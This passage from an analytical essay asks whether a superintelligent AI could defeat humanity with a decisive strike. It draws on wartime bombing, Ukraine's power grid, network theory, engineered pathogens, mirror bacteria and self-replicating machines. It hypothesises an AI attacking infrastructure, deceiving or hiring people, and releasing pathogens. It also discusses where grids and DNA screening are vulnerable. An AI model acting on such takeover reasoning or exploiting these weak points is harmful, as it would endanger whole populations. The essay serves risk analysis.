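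Human attackers also tend to expect too much from the first blow. War on the Rocks gives the example of Germany in 1941, which planned to destroy the Soviet army and win within a few months. A superintelligence might forecast better, and so might attack less often but with much better odds. It would still have to guess how long a frightened and angry population would keep fighting, which neither side may know beforehand.

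Once a war has begun, human attackers get tired, quarrel with allies and give in to outside pressure. Israel withdrew from the Sinai in 1957 largely because the United States insisted. An AI would have fewer reasons to stop, and it could coordinate a second and third wave before the defenders had understood the first. Betts, quoted in War on the Rocks, says such raids aim to "keep the victim reeling when his plans dictate he should be reacting".

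A machine would still need enough weapons and have to find its targets. Countries it had not attacked could help the victims. Defenders can also prepare without knowing its intentions. In the week before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence did not expect an attack, but the army still increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 because the Syrian forces opposite were strong enough to be dangerous. Gat credits that decision, and an earlier one to station a reserve brigade closer to the front, with saving the Golan.

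## The bombing of Germany's war economy and Ukraine's power grid

An attacker who cannot destroy a country's armed forces may try to destroy the economy that supplies them. The Allies tried this against Germany in the Second World War, and Russia has been attacking Ukraine's electricity system since October 2022. Both campaigns did enormous damage, but neither came close to winning the war in a single attack. The defenders relied on dispersal (spreading production over many sites), redundancy (keeping more machines, routes or stocks than they normally need) and hardening (making each site harder to destroy).

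### German factories

The best evidence on Germany comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected several hundred plants and cities, seized official records and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders. The Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of the country's homes. Yet German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944.

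Germany could absorb so much damage partly because it had been using its economy inefficiently. Many factories ran only one shift a day, and spare machines were plentiful. Most plants were on the edges of cities, where the British night raids did less damage, and production in a bombed city usually recovered substantially within a few weeks. The worst raids, on Hamburg in 1943, alarmed the government. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly, but no later raid on a city caused the same shock.

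German output might have risen faster without the bombing, so its rise does not prove that the bombing achieved little. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the bombing of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, stopped the growth in arms production for the rest of 1943.

The Survey found no evidence that the raids on Germany's ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. Ball bearings had looked like an ideal target because almost every war machine needed them and about half of Germany's supply came from around one town, Schweinfurt. An American raid in August 1943 cut the town's output to 35 percent of its previous level by September. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and stayed away for four months. The Germans used that time to disperse the industry, draw on their stocks and redesign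 equipment to use other kinds of bearings.

The aircraft industry recovered in much the same way. In early 1944, the Allies hit every German aircraft plant they knew about. The raids badly damaged the buildings, but most of the machine tools inside still worked, and a special staff moved production into many small workshops. Germany accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. However, moving plants to disperse production had caused part of the sharp fall in fighter output in late 1943.

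Hardening worked well for the few things Germany had the resources to harden. Bombs could not penetrate the 12-foot concrete roofs over its submarine bases. But a programme to move fuel production underground was unfinished when the war ended.

### Fuel and railways

Fuel was much harder to protect. Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel in 13 large, complex synthetic-fuel plants that it could not easily divide into workshops. The Allies began attacking them in May 1944. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. It recovered slightly in November and December but never approached its April level.

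As with ball bearings, the Germans repaired the plants quickly, using up to 350,000 workers. The difference was that the bombers kept coming back. The Survey's account of Leuna, the largest plant, shows how this worked:

| Attacks in 1944 | Time to restart | Output before the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | About 10 days | Partial |
| May 28 | 6 days | 75 percent of capacity by early July |
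| July 7 | 2 days | 53 percent by July 19 |
| July 20 | 3 days | 35 percent by July 27 |
| July 28 and 29, then five more by October 7 | 11 weeks after July 29 | 28 percent by November 20 |

From the first attack until the end of the war, Leuna's output averaged 9 percent of capacity. Keeping output that low took 22 attacks and more than 18,000 tons of bombs, largely because few bombs hit anything important. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*, about 15 percent of the bombs in the oil campaign directly hit their targets.

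The fuel shortage crippled the German air force even though it had thousands of new aircraft. The shortage cut pilot training and reduced the time for running in new engines from two hours to half an hour. In early 1945, 1,200 German tanks on the Vistula ran out of fuel, and the Soviet army overran them.

The attacks also damaged industries that the Allies had not been aiming at, because those industries relied on the same few sites. Two of the synthetic fuel plants made 60 percent of Germany's nitrogen, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser, and by the end of the war workers were padding shells with rock salt. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it depended on hydrogen from the Leuna fuel plant.

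Heavy attacks on the railways and canals from September 1944 finally broke the German economy. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August to 214,000 in early March 1945, and factories ran out of coal. Dispersing production had probably made matters worse, because parts once moved within a single factory now had to be shipped across the country. But Allied armies overran the front before the collapse had its full effect there.

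The Allies may have missed an easier target in Germany's power stations. They decided against a campaign to bomb them, partly because they thought Germany could switch electricity between regions. The Survey concluded that they were wrong, and that losing 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity. German officials had worried that the Allies would discover this. Nobody tested the estimate, but it suggests that better information would have helped the attackers more than additional bombs. A superintelligence might be very good at finding weaknesses of this kind.

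### Ukraine's power grid

Russia has run something close to that test in Ukraine. On November 23, 2022, it fired about 70 missiles at the power system. The attack disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear power stations from the grid and left most of the country without electricity. Engineers reconnected the stations within two days.

Russia kept attacking, and the losses added up over four years. The first four figures below come from the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) and cover power stations that operators can turn up or down on demand.

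| Date | Available capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | About 38 |
| After the first year of war | About 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before winter 2024/25 | 15 |
| Before winter 2025/26 | 17.6 or 14 |
| Before winter 2026/27 | 12 |

The first-year loss includes stations that Russia captured, such as the huge Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so missiles did not cause all of it. Ukraine's energy ministry expected 17.6 gigawatts of capacity for the winter of 2025/26. bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*, which cites the energy minister, gives 14 gigawatts for that winter and is also the source of the latest figure. The two figures for that winter probably count different things, such as all existing capacity and the capacity that can run. Demand on a cold day is about 18 gigawatts.

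Crews can often fix power lines or bypass part of a substation within hours or days, but power stations take months to repair. Large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, can take more than a year to replace because manufacturers build them to order. New strikes may also undo repairs. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power station near Kyiv in spring 2024, and Ukraine rebuilt it, but 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish their repairs, much as happened at Leuna.

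Imports have helped Ukraine a great deal. It connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022 and could count on up to 2.1 gigawatts from its neighbours in winter, according to the IEA. Small generators have been slower to arrive. Dispersing supply among them makes sense because, as the IEA notes, small gas plants and wind turbines are harder and more expensive to attack than large power stations. But *An Important Message* (Hoffmann and Lapatina, 2026) puts Ukraine's decentralised capacity at only 0.7 to 1.8 gigawatts, depending on the source. Last winter's shortfall reached 7 gigawatts.

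Ukraine's hardening programme has had mixed results. By the summer of 2026, about half of the electricity infrastructure around Kyiv reportedly had shelters that could stop a drone. Shelters that can withstand a direct hit from a heavy missile are much harder to build. In 2024 the government said work on them had begun at 22 substations, but the grid operator had not finished any by October 2025, and there were reportedly no new contracts by July 2026.

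*Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Ukraine's power system nevertheless avoided collapse in the winter of 2025/26 but remains highly vulnerable. Cities had long blackouts, and many people lost their heating in freezing weather. Attacks on heating also strain the grid, because people turn to electric heaters when their radiators go cold (Kurylenko, 2026, *Gas, heat and electricity. What awaits Ukrainians this winter*). The gas network is sturdier. It has alternative routes, and its compressors run on gas from the pipes, so it usually keeps working during a blackout.

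Russia has since concentrated more on the grid's hubs. On November 20, 2026, it hit the Western Ukrainian substation, one of the most important in the network. The headline of *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine* (Culverwell, 2026) describes it as the largest in Europe. *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid* (Shakhova, 2026) reports that nuclear plants had to reduce their output because the damaged grid could not carry it. Ukraine more than tripled its imports the next day. During earlier blackouts it had even exported electricity, because some regions had a surplus they could not send to the regions that needed it.

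Russia has inflicted great suffering, but Ukraine's government and army are still functioning after more than four years of war. This is largely because Ukrainian crews keep repairing the grid, but also because Russia has to pay for every missile and many do not get through. A weapon that could hit all the important substations on the same day, and hit them again before crews could repair them, would be much harder to withstand.

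### Why some networks hold together

In the early 1960s, Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked out how a communications network could survive a nuclear attack, so that American leaders could still order retaliation after losing many of their stations. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he simulated grids of stations and counted how many survivors remained in the largest connected group. If a network has only just enough links to connect its stations, losing one station can cut off everything beyond it. Baran found that about three links per station were enough to keep nearly all the survivors connected, even after very heavy losses.

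In most real networks, links are spread less evenly than in Baran's grids. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied networks in which most points have few links and a few hubs have very many. Random failures do little harm to such a network, because they mostly hit points with few links. But removing the most connected 5 percent of points from a simulated network doubled the typical distance between the remaining points. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports that a map of the Internet broke apart after a targeted attack on its hubs removed about 3 percent of its points. For a sample of the World Wide Web, the figure was 6.7 percent.

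These results are a poor guide to exactly how a power grid would fail. When a line fails, its electricity shifts immediately to the remaining lines and may overload them, whereas a message can wait or take a long detour. The substation with the most connections may also not carry the most power. This can make a grid more fragile than its map suggests. In August 2003, a few power lines in Ohio touched trees, and the resulting chain of failures cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most of them had electricity again within two days, because automatic switches had disconnected the equipment before it was seriously damaged. An attacker who wants a long blackout therefore has to destroy equipment.

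Redundant systems, like nuclear arsenals, are much less reliable when their parts share a weakness. Suppose a city has three power lines, any one of which can supply it, and an attack has an independent 10 percent chance of cutting each line. The chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If the city needs two working lines, the chance of a shortage is 2.8 percent, so the risk also depends on how much spare capacity each line has.

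Now suppose that all three lines pass through the same substation, and the attack has a 2 percent chance of destroying it. Even if one line is enough, the chance of a blackout is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1 percent

which is about 21 times higher than before. A fourth line would barely help, since it would only reduce the risk to about 2.0 percent. Hardening the substation so that the attack had only a 0.2 percent chance of destroying it would reduce the risk to 0.3 percent. Leuna was a common cause of this type for German fuel, rubber and explosives.

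### Are modern societies more fragile?

Some people think a modern country would cope much worse than wartime Germany did. Germany had spare machines and large stocks, while many companies today save money by having parts delivered just before they need them. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Power companies keep few spare large transformers, and a spare that fits one site often doesn't fit another. Hackers might also be able to attack many grids at once through software the grids share.

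In 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported on an analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States. According to the analysis, losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. A memo at the commission suggested that if attackers also destroyed a transformer factory, the grid might be down for at least 18 months. The commission did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

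The 18-month figure is doubtful. It seems to include little allowance for improvisation, which Germany and Ukraine both did well, and engineers could probably restore parts of the grid long before they replaced every transformer. In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 large transformers at a substation in California. The power company rerouted electricity, avoided a major blackout and repaired the site in 27 days. But the attack hit only one substation, and the rest of the grid was intact.

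Shortages also take effect at different speeds. Existing chips would keep working if the factories stopped, so most of the harm would come over years. A long blackout would stop water pumps, fuel pumps and refrigerators within days. The pessimists are therefore most convincing about electricity, because so much else depends on it and the grid's scarcest parts take so long to replace.

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the upper end of damage in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). In one scenario, the Soviet Union attacked American oil refineries with only ten missiles, carrying 80 warheads in total. The attack destroyed about two-thirds of the country's refining capacity and killed around five million people, but the country survived. In the largest scenario, an attack on a wide range of military and economic targets killed between 35 and 77 percent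 of Americans. The survivors would then have to restart production before their stocks of food, fuel and other essentials ran out. If they failed, the economy would continue to shrink and more people would die. The office thought that the effects it could not calculate were at least as important as those it could.

Dispersal and redundancy offer little protection against an attack of that size, because it destroys the spare parts and kills the people who would do the repairs. But such an attack would take thousands of warheads, and American submarines could still retaliate.

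A global attack would also cut off help from abroad, which has been vital to Ukraine. Its neighbours sell it electricity and its allies pay for replacement equipment. If an attacker disabled every country's grid at once, all of those countries would compete for the same few transformers. The attacker would need a weapon far cheaper per target than a missile, and would have to find the weak points of hundreds of differently built grids without having tested its attack on most of them.

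## Engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that somebody has built or altered to do more harm. A contagious one is an obvious candidate for a decisive weapon because it spreads from one victim to the next at no extra cost, while an attacker using missiles has to buy another for every new target. It would scale better than any weapon used so far, and it might spread for weeks before anyone noticed. But it would need weeks or months to reach most of the world, and it would almost certainly miss some people, including some with nuclear weapons.

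### How epidemics grow

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. *R* depends on how people live as well as on the disease. For the first strain of Covid, *R* was about 3 before people took precautions, and for measles it is usually between 12 and 18 where nobody is immune.

Immunity lowers *R* because some contacts no longer lead to infection. If *R* starts at 3 and two in every three people become immune, each case infects only one other person and the outbreak stops growing. The share of immune people needed for this is the herd-immunity threshold:

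threshold = 1 − 1/*R*

To stop a disease with an *R* of 3, 67 percent of people must be immune. For an *R* of 15, the figure is 93 percent. If a vaccine blocked only 80 percent of transmission, 83 percent of people would need it to stop a disease with an *R* of 3.

The speed of an outbreak also depends on the generation time, the average gap between one person's infection and the infections they cause. While *R* stays constant,

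doubling time = generation time × ln 2 ÷ ln *R*

With a generation time of five days and an *R* of 3, infections double about every 3.2 days. Covid cases grew about that fast in parts of Europe in early March 2020.

### The race to a vaccine

Suppose 100 people have a new disease, and the number of people infected doubles every three days. Infecting all 8 billion people would take about 26 doublings, or 79 days if nothing slowed the spread. On day 40, only about one person in 8,000 would have caught it.

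In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal called the 100 Days Mission, which is to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. In this example, even that vaccine would arrive three weeks after the last infection, and companies would still have to make and distribute billions of doses. The Covid vaccines, which were the fastest ever developed, took over three times as long:

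| Step | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | January 13, 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a trial dose | March 16, 2020 | 65 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | November 9, 2020 | 303 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | December 2, 2020 | 326 |
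| Half the world's people have had a first dose | Around the end of October 2021 | About 660 |

Real outbreaks slow down long before they reach everyone. As more people recover or die, fewer are left to infect. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random, a disease with an *R* of 3 infects 94 percent of people and then dies out, leaving 480 million uninfected. Real people mostly meet the same family, friends and colleagues, so an infected person's contacts have often had the disease already. The disease also needs a traveller to reach the next town. People also become more careful. In March 2020, many began staying at home before their governments told them to.

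Small differences in how much people reduce *R* have enormous effects. Suppose defenders notice the outbreak on day 20, have a vaccine on day 120, and need 60 more days to distribute it. With an initial *R* of 3 and a generation time of five days, there would be about 8,000 infections when they noticed.

| *R* from day 20 | Doubling time | Infections by day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 days | Everyone, by day 83 |
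| 2 | 5 days | Everyone, by day 120 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 days | 3.5 billion |
| 1.2 | 19 days | 2.8 million |

These figures ignore growing immunity, which would considerably reduce the totals in the first three rows. Even so, the defenders do not need a vaccine within 79 days if they can keep *R* close to 1. Reducing *R* from 3 to 1.2 means preventing 60 percent of infections. Many countries did at least that well during Covid lockdowns, though the lockdowns caused great hardship, against a disease that killed around one in a hundred of those it infected. People would probably take more care to avoid a disease that killed half its victims. But the workers who run the water, power and food supply might also stay at home, and a society can't last 180 days without them while it waits for a vaccine.

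### Whether a disease could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate climate change. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat.

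A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 survivors. If the survival rate were the same everywhere, about 40 of them would be in Iceland and about 145,000 in India. Vermeer's team thought it was probably possible to design pathogens with a combined lethality close to 100 percent. They thought the main difficulty would be reaching communities that would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening.

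The 1918 influenza pandemic suggests that isolation can work very well. American Samoa kept ships away and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

The nearest thing to a deliberate test on a whole population began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus among wild rabbits. The virus at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, and the population reportedly fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years. It then recovered, because milder strains took over and the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance. Humans breed far too slowly to become resistant in the same way, but the case shows how hard it is to wipe out a large, scattered population with one disease.

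The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team considered only three methods, although a superintelligence might think of others. It also disputes the team's view that a pathogen attack would need many capable robots, since an AI could hire people to do the work or trick them into it. This is a good point, at least for the early stages. The Observatory's broader objection is that an AI already in power could take its time causing extinction. That makes the pathogen less important, because the AI would have won by some other means.

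According to The Sociable, the RAND team concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it, and that even then "an actor would need to overcome significant constraints". Killing everyone would serve no purpose for a state or an AI that wanted to rule. An attacker with the only vaccine might demand surrender in exchange for it, but the victims could study any doses they received and try to copy them.

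### Mirror bacteria

Vaccines and natural immunity both rely on the immune system recognising an invader. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, 2024), 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might largely escape this recognition. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

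The immune system works partly by fitting its own molecules to those of an invader, and they may not fit the mirror-image molecules of mirror bacteria, just as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. Common Dreams quotes the scientists' conclusion that mirror bacteria "could broadly evade many immune defenses of humans, animals, and plants". The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Two of the scientists explain in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could therefore spread through soil and water like an invasive species and become a permanent source of infection. Avoiding other people would then offer little protection, because even an island community that had escaped an ordinary pandemic could catch the disease from the soil.

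This makes mirror bacteria one of the few proposed biological threats that might come close to passing the test of completeness. But this is very uncertain, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the evidence comes from mirror molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Mirror bacteria might also grow slowly or not at all in many places, because much of the food there would have the wrong handedness.

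Scientists reacted unusually quickly. Some who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror life, and Think Global Health reports that all known research with that goal has stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

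Research on individual mirror molecules continues because they could make useful drugs and cannot reproduce. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group set up to discuss these risks, warned that other kinds of research might still lead to mirror life. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the United Nations' scientific advisory board reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, saying that progress could lower the cost of creating mirror life and enable a wider range of people to try.

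The original warning estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same range almost two years later. Scientists cannot yet make all the mirror parts, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. If AI took over much of the research, the wait could be considerably shorter, although the experiments would still take time.

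A mirror bacterium used as a weapon would be almost impossible to aim or stop. It could infect the attacker's own people and destroy their crops and livestock, so it would appeal only to someone who wanted to do as much harm as possible, or to an AI that did not need a living world.

### Detection, masks and clean air

Defenders would gain a great deal by detecting outbreaks earlier. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when it is a tenth as large gains about ten days. The most ambitious method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can be used without knowing which pathogen to look for. It works on sewage, nasal swabs and particles filtered from the air.

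Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, estimate how much sequencing the United States would need to detect a "silent" pathogen, one that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. They recommend sequencing 145 billion short fragments of genetic material a day from aircraft toilet waste at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer fragments a day from nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. The airport figure is so large because most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in ten billion came from the new pathogen, the 145 billion sequenced each day would include only about 14 from it.

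Patel and colleagues want to protect essential workers from a "fast" pathogen with elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth. If the masks also filter exhaled air, the risk of transmission between two masked workers might fall to about a hundredth. The masks work against any airborne pathogen, so a country can stockpile them before it knows what the next one will be.

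Patel and colleagues also want air cleaning in essential workplaces equivalent to replacing all the air in a room 2.5 times an hour. In a room that already gets one air change an hour, this would raise the total to 3.5 and reduce the amount of virus in well-mixed air by about 71 percent. If people caught the disease only in such rooms, and their risk fell in proportion, *R* would drop from 3 to about 0.86 and the outbreak would shrink. But people also infect each other at home and in close conversation, where cleaning the air helps less.

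Buildings can clean their air more than this without new ventilation, which Rethink Priorities describes as expensive or even impossible to add to many of them. Filters can provide the 8 to 12 air changes an hour that American hospitals aim for. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill microbes with 222-nanometre light, could do even better. This light barely penetrates the skin, whereas people should avoid direct exposure to the older 254-nanometre lamps. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested far-ultraviolet lamps in a room-sized chamber and measured an effect equal to 184 air changes an hour. Furniture and shadows would probably reduce the benefit in ordinary rooms. The lamps also produce some ozone.

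For a "saturating" pathogen, which multiplies in the environment as mirror bacteria might, people would need sealed suits and shelters supplied with filtered air. Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes, so this defence barely exists. They assumed that governments would act quickly and the public would cooperate, and the full RAND report (2025) calls the analysis "not precise or conclusive". Still, the calculations suggest that a rich country could afford much better protection than it has now.

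Screening is meant to stop an attack much earlier. Many companies sell custom DNA, and most of the large ones check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Members of the main industry group say they account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that better DNA synthesis and design are straining rules based on lists of known sequences and organisms. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. A determined state could avoid commercial screening by making its own DNA.

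### How much AI helps attackers and defenders

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks related to virus research. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

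So few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

These results are out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice explained part of the failure. The 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, though some of the difficulty came from unfamiliar manual work.

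AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, and AI models working alone often did better still. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which a 2025 model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

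Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons". Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is more cautious about inferring danger from test scores and examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Written tests don't measure whether someone can obtain materials, avoid attention and keep an experiment working for months. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks failed.

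For a decisive weapon, help for experts matters more than help for beginners, because a known disease released by a beginner would be unlikely to defeat the world. In the *System Card* for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one, but was somewhat uncertain about this.

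Biological design tools are also improving. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI model that designed the complete genome of a working virus, although the virus infects only bacteria. They also cite a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 AI tools for biology had safeguards.

Companies restrict their general models but also want biologists to use them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic began blocking about 85 percent fewer biology requests in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but still barred areas such as virology. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of people hiding their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.

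There is less direct evidence on how much AI would help defenders in an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to be important for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs. But scientists needed only two days to design Moderna's Covid vaccine, so a faster design would have saved almost no time. The remaining 324 days before the first authorisation went mainly on trials and manufacturing. AI could save more time if it were used before an outbreak to prepare vaccines and drugs against whole families of viruses. An attacker with better AI would face a similar limit, because the attacker would also have to test its designs on living things.

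### Who could risk using one

A government that released a highly contagious disease would probably infect its own people. It could vaccinate them first, but a campaign to vaccinate millions of people would be hard to hide, and the pathogen might mutate enough to escape the vaccine. Despite this risk, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after it had signed the treaty banning such weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the disaster and would also limit its use for conquering the world.

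An AI could not catch the disease, so it would lack this reason for restraint. It might also care less about the collapse of trade or the deaths of allies. Its dependence on human technicians would give it a reason to hold back, but only until robots could replace them.

The usual defences assume human attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that recommends keeping information and materials away from lone attackers and deterring states, which mostly cannot be kept from getting them. A superintelligent AI would already have much of the information, and threats of infection would not deter it. It would still need a laboratory, supplies, and people or robots to do the experiments, so until it had its own, controls meant for lone attackers, such as DNA screening, could stop it too.

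Good defences might also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Guerra (2026) suggests in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that a rapid response to outbreaks could do this. Such deterrence would work on any attacker that weighs its chances, including an AI.

The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent, because the victims might never find out who was responsible. Scientists and intelligence agencies were still arguing about the origin of Covid years after it appeared. But an attacker could not count on staying hidden, and a pathogen would not disarm anyone quickly. American missile submarines typically spend about 77 days at sea, almost as long as the unchecked outbreak would take to infect the whole world. A crew that sailed just before the first infections could remain healthy throughout, with its missiles ready to fire.

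## Self-replicating machines

A self-replicating machine, like a contagious disease, would let an attacker start with a few weapons and end up with billions. Unlike a disease, it could also mine ore, carry a gun or obey orders. The term covers two very different technologies. Molecular replicators would be about the size of bacteria and would live on plants, animals, air or sunlight. A self-replicating robot industry would consist of mines, factories and robots of ordinary size that no longer needed human workers. Nobody has built either, but the robot industry would require much less new science.

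### What a machine needs to copy itself

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his imaginary machine, which moves around in a "sea" of spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It follows the tape to find the right parts and join them into a second machine. It then copies the tape onto the second machine's blank one and switches that machine on. Because the machine duplicates the tape, the tape never has to describe itself. This answered an earlier argument that no machine could copy itself, because it would have to contain a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end.

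A universal constructor is a machine that can carry out any computation, manipulate the kinds of matter and energy it is made of, and build anything the available types of parts allow. If it is made of those same parts and has a description of itself, it can copy itself. Von Neumann proved this in an abstract model, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states.

His proof leaves open where the parts come from. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could "reproduce" easily, but it would depend on the factory that made everything else. Engineers use the term closure for a system's ability to supply all its own materials, parts and assembly techniques.

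A NASA summer study in 1980 tried to design a factory with complete closure, meaning that it would supply everything it needed. Earlier studies had assumed that such a factory could supply at most 90 to 96 percent of its own materials. The NASA team planned to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon and let it grow. Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the seed would be 120 metres across and use 1.7 megawatts of solar power. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract the useful elements, cast and machine the parts, and assemble them. A seven-ton plant would make the computer chips.

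The factory would copy itself in a year, but the team assumed this figure instead of deriving it from a finished design. A rival lunar plant, described in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), would take 90 days, with about four tons of specialised parts from Earth for each copy. Seven doublings would produce 127 new plants, which would need about 500 tons of parts from Earth, half of them for the last doubling. Imports grow as fast as the factory does, so even the few parts it can't make for itself eventually limit the whole system.

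Self-replication is still very attractive because it can greatly shorten large manufacturing jobs. In one study cited by Freitas and Merkle, a 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant could copy itself and the number of plants doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and they could finish the job in another six.

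### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular replicators famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines that could build almost anything by assembling molecules one at a time. He also warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat nearly everything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

Drexler later argued, with Chris Phoenix in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), that molecular manufacturing does not require such machines, or anything else that moves around and feeds itself. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) had already described a large factory containing many tiny fabricators, which together could build a duplicate of the factory. It could not forage for raw materials, so it could not replicate out of control. Grey goo would be very hard to make, and nobody would have much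 reason to try. Drexler and Phoenix worried more about the ordinary weapons that nanofactories might produce.

This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about an attacker who wants to destroy the world's defenders and can design whatever it likes. Physical limits matter more than incentives in that case.

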